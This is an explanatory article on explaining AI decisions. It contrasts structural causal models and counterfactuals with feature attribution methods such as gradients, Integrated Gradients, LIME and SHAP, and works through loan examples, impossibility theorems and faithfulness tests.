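# Causal models and feature attributions as explanations of AI decisions

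## What is being explained, and the parts of a causal model

An explanation of an AI decision is an answer to why a system gave a particular output. Explainable AI, the field that works on such answers, offers two main kinds. A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to one output. A causal account identifies the events that led to the output, based on either a model of how one thing produces another or a record of what the system did. Either kind can be faithful, meaning true of the process that produced the output, or convincing but wrong. The two kinds sometimes disagree, partly because "why" covers several questions.

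### Three questions about one refused loan

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender's program adds the salary to five times the balance and grants the loan if the total reaches $225,000. This applicant's total is $200,000, so the program denies the loan.

Someone might want to know how the program treats applicants in general. They would then need an explanation of a function, a rule that takes a list of features (here salary and balance) and returns one output. In machine learning, a "model" is such a function. This one is easy to explain, since the whole explanation is that a dollar in the bank counts for as much as five dollars of salary. A large neural network is also a function, but nobody can hold its parameters in mind. As Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can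 we trust opaque systems?*, the most faithful explanation of such a network would be a complete description of it. People cannot follow such a description, so any explanation they can use must leave things out.

The inputs also have causes outside the program. In the example, people save 30% of their salary, so a higher salary also means a higher balance, but this relationship is not part of the program. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the person from the program by giving every feature two variables: the true feature, which belongs to the person, and the input, which is the number the algorithm receives. These variables are normally equal, but if the applicant asks what salary would have been enough, there are two correct answers. If a clerk types a higher salary into the form and leaves the balance alone, it takes $100,000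 to reach the threshold. If the applicant actually earns more, $85,000 is enough, because the balance rises too.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, gives a more absurd example. Suppose customers with more than $1 million in savings take out a safety deposit box. Every applicant with a box then gets a loan, and a machine-learning model might learn to predict approval from the box alone. An explanation that cites the box would be correct about that model but useless as advice, since renting a box does not increase an applicant's savings. Beckers concludes that explanations meant to guide action need a causal model of the world, while measures of association, among which Beckers counts feature attributions, are enough to explain the model's own behaviour. Janzing and colleagues, however, consider even explaining the model's behaviour a causal task, because a program's inputs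 cause its output.

The remaining question is what happened in this run, when the program processed this applicant's data. Most people who ask why the bank turned them down are asking this. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research on how people explain things to each other, and describes everyday explanations as being about why particular facts came about, not about general relationships. They are also contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, the answer is that the animal has eight legs, not six. If they ask why it didn't choose octopus, which also has eight, the answer is that the program only classifies arthropods. The answer changes with the contrast, even though the picture and the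 label are the same. Loans are a convenient example because the contrast is usually obvious (refused instead of granted).

Other authors sort the questions in similar ways. Schuster and Boge list single predictions, the whole model and structures in the data as things a method might explain. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, uses the headings data, model and decision. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world and falls under data, questions about feature weights fall under model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" falls under decision. Neither list has a separate category for the steps a program took in one run. A program can run a check for some applicants and skip it for others, but its function doesn't show this because it only pairs inputs with outputs.

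### Variables, equations and background conditions

The standard tool for causal questions is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give the usual definition. There is a set of variables that the model explains, a set of background variables whose values come from outside the model, and one equation for each explained variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and background conditions. For the loan:

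- salary = u₁
- balance = 0.3 × salary + u₂
- loan = granted if salary + 5 × balance is at least 225,000, and refused otherwise

Here u₁ stands for whatever determined this person's salary, and u₂ for everything other than salary that affects the balance, such as an inheritance or a bad year. Once u₁ and u₂ have values, we can calculate the other variables by working down the list of equations, as long as the equations contain no loops, meaning that no variable is among its own causes.

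Unlike ordinary algebraic equations, the equations in a causal model have a direction. The equation balance = 0.3 × salary + u₂ can be rearranged into a formula for the salary, but the salary does not depend on the balance. Adding $10,000 to someone's account will not make their employer pay them more. Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that an equation of this type for X does not imply the rearranged equation for Y.

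An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts it off from its usual causes. Formally, it replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Under do(balance = 30,000), the salary stays at $75,000, the total comes to exactly $225,000, and the program grants the loan. Learning that an applicant has $30,000 in the bank would be evidence about their salary, because salaries affect balances, but setting the balance to $30,000 would not be.

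The same kind of model can describe software. For a neural network without randomness, Karimi treats the layers and outputs as the variables and the input as the background condition, which is fixed for a single pass through the network. If the network uses randomness, the random draws are also part of the background.

### Counterfactuals in three steps

A counterfactual is what would have happened in this same case had some variable taken another value, such as whether the applicant would have got the loan with a salary of $85,000. This is hard to work out because "this same case" means the same person, with the same inheritance and the same bad year, which the bank never observes. The standard procedure handles this in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

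1. Infer the background conditions from what happened. The salary was $75,000, so u₁ is 75,000. Thirty percent of that is $22,500 and the balance was $25,000, so u₂ is 2,500.
2. Change the variable. Replace the equation for salary with salary = 85,000.
3. Recompute everything else, keeping u₂ as it was. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. That lands exactly on the threshold, and the loan goes through.

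The first step ties the answer to this applicant. For someone whose u₂ is zero, a salary of $85,000 gives a balance of $25,500 and a total of $212,500, and the program still refuses. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that these steps define what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model, rather than estimate something that has a meaning apart from the model. So the answer can be no better than the equations, and it depends heavily on how the background conditions enter them.

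It also differs from two other answers that are easy to mistake for it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use an example with three variables: X = u₁, Y = X + u₂ and Z = X + Y + u₃, where each background variable is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In one case X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2, so u₁ = 1, u₂ = 1 and u₃ = −1. The three answers can be compared by asking about Y = 3.

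| Question | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Among cases where Y happens to be 3, what are X and Z? | 1.5 on average | 4.5 on average |
| If someone sets Y to 3 in a fresh case, what will X and Z be? | 0 on average | 3 on average |
| In this case, had someone set Y to 3, what would X and Z have been? | exactly 1 | exactly 3 |

The top row shows an association, and X is high there because a high Y usually results from a high X. The middle row shows an intervention, so Y is no longer evidence about X. Only the bottom row describes the case that actually occurred. Its Z matches the average in the middle row only by coincidence, and a case with a different u₃ would not match.

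Backtracking is a rival reading of counterfactuals that keeps all the equations intact and supposes that the background was different. If Y had been 3, perhaps u₂ was 2 and Z is 3, or X was 2 and Z is 4, or each moved halfway and Z is 3.5. Backtracking gives no single answer without a rule for which background counts as closest to the real one. Psychologists have found that people switch between the two readings depending on context, and von Kügelgen and colleagues treat them as useful for different tasks, with backtracking suited to diagnosis.

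Backtracking can give wrong answers about what caused what. Suppose a pay cut both shrinks someone's savings and makes them cancel a holiday. If the holiday had gone ahead, there would have been no pay cut, so the savings would have been larger. That reasoning wrongly implies that cancelling the holiday shrank the savings. The philosopher David Lewis ruled out backtracking for this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Pearl's interventions also rule it out, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes.

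### General causes, single cases and events

Philosophers distinguish type causation, which is general, from token (or actual) causation, which concerns a single case. Halpern illustrates the first with "smoking causes lung cancer" and the second with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year. Some philosophers deny that type causation is a separate relation and read general causal claims as generalisations over single cases.

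The distinction between what causes a kind of event in general and what caused one instance of it matters in practice because a general cause may play no part in a particular case. Drowsy driving causes crashes, but a drowsy driver can crash because a tyre burst. So someone could know a bank's lending rule perfectly and still not know which part of it led to a particular refusal.

A structural causal model can support either kind of claim. It describes a population when each setting of the background conditions has a probability, and a single case when those conditions are fixed. *From Type to Token* (2026) makes this point about Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causes, which is built on such models. It also notes that the account assumes the equations and background conditions are already known and gives no method for finding them. The equations for the lender's program are easy to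 get because they are the code, but the claim that people save 30% of their salary does not come from the code and may be wrong.

Single-case causation relates events. An event here is a variable taking a particular value in a particular run, such as "the credit check failed". Philosophers have argued at length about what events are. In Donald Davidson's example, a metal ball spins on a hotplate while it heats up. The spinning and the heating occur in the same place at the same time, but only the heating warms the surrounding air, so they seem to be two events. The builder of a causal model settles such cases by stipulation, using one variable for spinning and another for temperature.

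Causal models also make absences easier to handle. If Anna fails to water a plant and it dies, a model can represent her failure as "watered = no", a value like any other. Some philosophers deny that such a failure is an event, because nothing happened, and a few deny that absences can cause anything. Treating absences as values is useful for software, where it often matters that some step never ran.

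The drawback is that a causal model's answers depend heavily on which variables the modeller picks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) adapts an example from Fred Dretske in which Susan steals a bike from a shop that catches every thief. If the variable is what Susan steals, stealing the bike did not cause her arrest, because she would also have been arrested for stealing the canoe. If the variable is what Susan does to the bike, the same theft did cause her arrest, because she would not have been arrested for buying it.

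### Two banks that grant the same loans

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, invented a lender called the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is male and rejects everyone else outright. Call it Bank 1. Its procedure has three equations:

- check = the applicant is male
- failed = check, and credit is bad
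- loan = the applicant is male, and not failed

Bank 2 is a mirror image, made up for comparison and not part of their paper. It looks at credit first, and considers gender only if the credit is good:

- look = credit is good
- failed = look, and the applicant is female
- loan = credit is good, and not failed

With two genders and two credit ratings, there are only four kinds of applicant, so a table can show each bank's decision for every kind.

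| Applicant | Bank 1: check | Bank 1: failed | Bank 1: loan | Bank 2: look | Bank 2: failed | Bank 2: loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, good credit | yes | no | **yes** | yes | no | **yes** |
| Male, bad credit (Bob) | yes | yes | **no** | no | no | **no** |
| Female, good credit | no | no | **no** | yes | yes | **no** |
| Female, bad credit (Alice) | no | no | **no** | no | no | **no** |

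The two loan columns are identical. Both banks lend only to men with good credit, so they compute the same function from gender and credit to a decision. Nobody could tell the banks apart just by sending in applications and reading the replies. Nor could they be told apart by any explanation method that takes only the function as input, including Shapley values, a popular way of dividing an output among the features. The banks differ only in the columns between the application and the reply.

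Alice and Bob have bad credit. Each applies to Bank 1 and Bank 2, and all four applications fail. Why did Bank 1 refuse Alice, and did Bank 2 refuse her for the same reason? The same questions apply to Bob.

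## What a feature attribution says about a decision

A feature attribution would give Alice two numbers, one for her gender and one for her credit. Attribution methods compute these scores from the function f, the particular input x, and usually a baseline to compare x with. Scores from different methods look similar but mean different things, so they are easy to confuse.

### Four ways to score a feature

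The simplest score is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to one feature:

∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The gradient for feature i measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. It needs no baseline. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier. For the lender that adds salary to five times the balance, the gradient of the total is 1 for salary and 5 for balance for every applicant. But the gradient of the decision is zero for both features unless the applicant is exactly on the threshold, because a tiny change in either feature doesn't change the decision.

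Neural networks have flat stretches like this too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would have been 0 if x had been 0. Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. It starts from a baseline input x′, travels in a straight line to x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

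IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along half of the line from the baseline to x and 0 along the other half. The score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the score is a feature's share of the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. A computer approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 points along the line. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture.

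The choice of baseline can determine which feature a decision is attributed to. The applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 was $25,000 short of the required total. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire shortfall to salary if the baseline is someone with the same balance and a salary of $100,000, but to the balance if the baseline is someone with the same salary and a balance of $30,000. Both baseline applicants just qualify for the loan, and both attributions are calculated correctly.

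LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no gradients, only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. It cuts the input into pieces that people can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and makes many copies with random pieces missing. It runs the model on every copy. Then it fits a simple model g to the results by minimising

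L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here L is the squared error of g, πₓ makes copies that resemble the original count more, and Ω penalises complexity. Usually g is a weighted sum of a few pieces, and the weights are the scores. A weight of 0.2 on a word means that, among inputs like this one, keeping the word raises the output by about 0.2.

Feature attributions can be very useful for finding bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism, and it got 94% of new messages right. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly non-linear even near the input in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though LIME can at least measure how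 poor the fit is.

The last method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

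where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the expected output moves when feature i appears, and average over all possible orders. The score is in the same units as the output, and it is the feature's share of the gap between this output and the average one. It is not the amount by which the output would change if the feature changed. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so software usually samples them. LIME and SHAP are close relatives, since Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns exactly the Shapley values under one particular choice of weights.

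### Completeness, linearity and removed features

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy two axioms that many people regard as requirements for a good attribution. The first is completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output (for SHAP, minus the average output). Gradients and LIME don't guarantee this.

The second is linearity. If one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Another version applies to a single model that adds up separate functions of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and so on. It requires the score for feature j to depend only on fⱼ. Together with completeness, this determines the score exactly, as fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the baseline value of fⱼ.

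When features interact, methods that satisfy the axioms can still give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues take f = min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values are ½ each, because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective. Such disagreements are common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

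Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: completeness (which they call local accuracy), a score of zero for missing features, and a score that never falls when a feature's contribution grows. But the proof takes v(S) as given, and much of the difficulty is in defining v(S). A program that requires a salary and a balance cannot run on a salary alone, so "removing" the balance means replacing it with something. There are two main options for the replacement.

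One way to calculate the output when only the salary is known is to condition, which means averaging the output over people who have this salary, with whatever balances they tend to have. The other is to intervene, which means setting the salary field to this value and averaging the output over balances drawn from the whole population. Janzing and colleagues show how much the choice matters with a program that copies its first field and ignores its second. Suppose each field is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the attributions to the two fields must add up to ½.

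| How to fill in a removed field | Expected output knowing only field 1 | Expected output knowing only field 2 | Score for field 1 | Score for field 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Intervene | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Conditioning gives half the credit to a field the program never uses, because the second field reveals the first. Janzing and colleagues concluded that intervening is right, since the task is to explain the program. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditioning, but to make the computation manageable they assumed that features are independent, which amounts to intervening. Janzing and colleagues therefore considered the approximation better than the definition, and worried that other researchers were "improving" SHAP by making it condition properly.

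Intervening runs the model on combinations of features that may hardly ever occur, such as a tiny salary with enormous savings, and a trained network's output there may mean very little. Conditioning stays close to realistic cases, but it requires estimating how all the features depend on one another. A third option, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), uses assumed causal relationships among the features. For describing what a program does, intervening is better, as Janzing and colleagues argue, because a score of 0.25 for a field the program ignores is wrong. Conditioning suits someone who wants to know what they can infer about the likely output from a feature.

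### The same scores at both banks

This dispute does not arise for the two banks if gender and credit are independent, because the conditional and interventional versions then give the same result. Suppose half of all applicants are male and half have good credit, with no correlation between the two. Only men with good credit get loans, so if a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average output is 0.25.

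For Alice, learning either feature first lowers the expected output from 0.25 to 0, and learning the other then changes nothing. Each feature changes the expected output by −0.25 in one order and by 0 in the other, so each scores the average, −0.125.

Bob's case is less symmetrical. If gender comes first, learning that he is male raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, and learning about his bad credit then lowers it to 0. If credit comes first, the output falls from 0.25 to 0, and his gender makes no difference. Averaged over the two orders, gender contributes +0.125 and credit −0.375. The same calculation covers the other two kinds of applicant.

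| Applicant | Loan | Score for gender | Score for credit | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, good credit | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| Male, bad credit (Bob) | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| Female, good credit | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| Female, bad credit (Alice) | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

Every row is complete, in that adding 0.25 to the last column gives the decision. The table is the same for both banks because the calculation used only the decisions.

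This is a sensible description of the lending rule, because the rule favours men and Bob's gender did count in his favour, even though he got no loan. It is an odd account of what happened to Alice. Her credit and her gender each get half of the blame, although Bank 1 turned her away without looking at her credit and Bank 2 turned her away before considering her gender. Urbaniak and colleagues criticise SHAP for this even split and trace it to reasoning from correlations. Correlation cannot fully explain the split, though, because gender and credit are uncorrelated here and the split is still exactly even. It is even because the function treats the two features alike.

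Many researchers want scores to behave this way. Sundararajan and colleagues made it an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Training can arrive at different parameters that compute the same function, depending on where it starts, and they think it undesirable for an explanation to vary with the starting point. Janzing and colleagues remark that the axiom is pointless for a method defined only in terms of functions, because a function has no implementation. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all satisfy the axiom. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, also satisfies it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

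Two well-known methods violate it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass the output back through a network layer by layer, and replace each unit's gradient with a ratio of changes relative to a baseline. Gradients obey the chain rule, so intermediate steps cancel out. These ratios in general do not. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the problem on two small networks:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
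- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after taking the inner maximum, and this never affects the output. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both networks output 1. Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second.

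Whether the axiom is desirable depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know if a lending rule disadvantages women should get the same answer from both banks, and a bank should not be able to improve its scores by reordering its code. But Alice might want to know whether anyone looked at her credit, and she cannot learn that from scores that satisfy the axiom. Violating the axiom does not by itself solve this problem. DeepLIFT's scores depend on a network's internal arrangement, but scores of 2 and −1 still don't identify what each internal step did.

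### The impossibility theorems

The scores discussed so far have at least described the function soundly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked how much someone can learn about the function from the scores alone. People often use scores to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. An applicant, for example, may take a positive score for income to mean that more income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

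They treat such inferences as a statistical test. Someone wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model as feature j moves within a distance δ of its present value, for example that the output rises or that it falls. This person sees the attribution and then accepts or rejects "rises", perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the chance of accepting "rises" when the output does rise. Sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the output falls. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the description. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The main theorem is that for every attribution method that is complete and linear, no test can do better:

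specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must put some weight on values beyond the distance δ. As stated, the theorem therefore covers only continuous features, not the two banks, where every variable is yes or no. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

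An example with one feature, income, shows how the proof works. Income is scaled so that the population is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the applicant is at 0. The model's score is 0 at the applicant's income, and within 0.2 of it the score either rises with income (slope 1) or falls (slope −1). Above 0.2 the score stays flat, and below −0.2 it continues without a jump along a straight line of slope β. With a single feature, completeness means the attribution equals the applicant's score minus the population's average score. That average is −0.16β whether the score rises or falls near the applicant, so the attribution is 0.16β in both cases.

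| Model | Effect of a small raise for this applicant | β | Average score | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | score rises | 6.25 | −1 | +1 |
| B | score falls | 6.25 | −1 | +1 |
| C | score rises | −6.25 | +1 | −1 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but a raise would help the applicant under one and hurt the applicant under the other. Models A and C give the same scores as each other for the applicant and everyone with a similar income, but their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution depends on how the model scores people far poorer than the applicant, and a suitable choice of β can give it any value. With more features, the proof builds a separate function for each one and adds them up. Linearity ensures that the sum keeps the attribution constructed for each feature.

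The theorem guarantees that there are two models that share an attribution but differ in exactly the respect someone wants to test. This is a stronger result than that two different models can share an attribution, which is unsurprising because any summary of a model loses something. But the theorem is about worst cases, and real models might never look like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues have two replies. In one, they consider the simple functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, any complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope more than a quarter of the time.

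The other reply is a set of experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations in *E. coli* and the ages of abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, the researchers trained ten neural networks from different random starts and picked 20 test examples. To measure each feature's actual effect, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether attributions could predict which direction gave higher outputs and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

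SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was near chance, but these results deserve less weight because the test treated single pixels as features, while people usually read saliency maps by region.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the theorem's limits. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour exactly, and they suspect that gradients did well on some tabular datasets because the networks there had learned fairly simple functions. Gradients are also perfectly reliable for small enough changes to the input, because they measure the model's slope at that point. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for small changes, because they depend on a baseline that may be far from the input. The proof covers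 the interventional version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but did not prove it.

### Replies and later results

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores of complete and linear methods such as SHAP. Some later papers misdescribe it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

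*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that the axioms imposed on attribution methods are too restrictive. It shows that when a model is close to linear, completeness, linearity and a score of zero for unused features together force any reasonably stable method to give nearly the same answer, the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The paper therefore keeps only linearity. It first assigns scores to very simple functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and then combines these scores by addition to score more complicated models. With one natural choice of starting scores, each feature's score is the model's average output with that feature held at its present value. This score still doesn't support predictions about changes, because with a single feature it is just f(x), which is 0 for models A, B and C.

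Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, and it extends to gradients. They imagine someone who knows only a model's general function type and then learns its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it narrows the functions the model could still be to a less complex set, where complexity means roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function's slope at one point barely constrains its values a short distance away.

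Feature attributions are more informative when more is known about the model. Gradients become informative if the model's function has limited slope and curvature, and SHAP does if the decision trees are shallow. This fits the experiments on tabular data, where gradients helped when the networks were probably simple. A developer could also vouch that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input, not just at one point. Without such information, a list of scores from a complex model is weak evidence about what the model would do, whatever method produced the scores.

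Correlated features cause a different problem. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of such features can at once reflect the model faithfully, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every feature in order. In their example, a lender's data contain income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining the model with different random seeds can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the rest. They found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable but requires treating some features as tied. However, the average describes what the data support, while the lender used only one of those models to refuse the loan.

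Several attribution methods can agree about a model and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient method to features inside a network instead of its inputs, and compared the scores with the measured effects of intervening on those features. In one part of the experiment, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but matched the measured effects poorly. These numbers come from one model on one task and may not carry over, but methods with similar mathematics can easily share the same mistakes.

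### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To learn whether a higher salary would get an application through, type a higher salary into the form. They work out how many runs this takes when the question is whether a model responds to a feature at all. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the aim is to detect a response of size ε somewhere within a distance δ. After n runs at random points, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real response with probability

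1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a response of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs give a chance of over 90%. That is practical for many models, but larger groups of features quickly become impractical to test unless the model has helpful structure.

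Four runs, one for each kind of applicant, are enough to learn each bank's entire lending rule. Alice would see from them that changing only her gender or only her credit would not have got her the loan at either bank.

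## What faithfulness means, and tests that change the input

Unlike the two banks, a large model has far too many possible inputs to try, so people rely on explanations of it and need a way to check those explanations.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that evaluations often mix up. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced an output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. A text generator trained on reasons written by people will produce plausible reasons for a model's decisions, but they may not match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning.

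People's opinions of an explanation therefore don't measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell that an explanation was true of the model would already understand the model. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the maps that looked sensible and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the output.

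Faithfulness comes in degrees because an explanation is an approximation that leaves things out. An explanation of a complex model will therefore diverge from the model on some inputs. If faithfulness were all or nothing, one such input would be enough to reject a method, and researchers have found them easily. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

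They found no agreed definition of the "process" either, only assumptions behind the existing tests. One is that two models use the same reasoning if and only if they make the same predictions. The two banks are a counterexample. Under this assumption, explaining Alice's two refusals differently would count as unfaithful, although it would be correct. Another is that a model's reasoning is similar whenever its inputs and decisions are similar. Tests of heat maps also assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which is false whenever features interact.

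### Removing features

If an attribution has found the features that matter, removing them should change the output. The deletion test removes features one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the output after each step. With n features, and x₍ₖ₎ for the input after k removals,

deletion score = (f(x₍₀₎) + f(x₍₁₎) + … + f(x₍ₙ₎)) / (n + 1)

This is roughly the area under a curve of the output against the number of removals, and a low score is good. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order, so there a high score is good. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are one-step versions for a chosen set r of top features:

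comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Good explanations have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero.

These tests have trouble when either of two features is enough to produce a decision and both are present. Both banks refuse any applicant who is female or has bad credit, and Alice is both. Suppose we remove a feature by replacing it with its favourable value. Alice is still refused if we remove either feature alone, so removing one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Removing features cumulatively only partly helps. Suppose the form also has a postcode, which both banks ignore, and that a refusal counts as 1.

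| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender, credit, postcode | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| gender, postcode, credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| postcode, gender, credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The best score goes to an order that correctly puts the postcode last. But the test gives the last two orders the same score, although one of them ranks an unused field first. The one-step measures conflict when r is her gender alone, because comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible result here, and sufficiency is also 0, the best.

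The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the removed feature. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score, using a standard image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. The ranking changed a great deal depending on whether they filled the removed pixels with a constant, noise or scrambled pieces of the image. They proved that this happens even for linear models. To see why, consider the lender's total for an applicant with a salary of $150,000 and a balance of $10,000. If removal means setting a field to zero, the salary matters more, because it supplies $150,000 of the total and the balance only $50,000. But the balance matters more if removal means adding the same amount of random noise to either field, because each dollar of balance counts five times.

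Removal also produces unnatural inputs. Classifiers aren't normally trained on photographs with blacked-out patches, so the output may drop because the picture is strange and not because the missing pixels were important. Picard and colleagues found that rankings by insertion score were much steadier than rankings by deletion score, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the classifier's training data. Methods therefore scored well mostly by quickly turning a blank image into something recognisable. None of the existing fills they tried removed the information while keeping the image natural.

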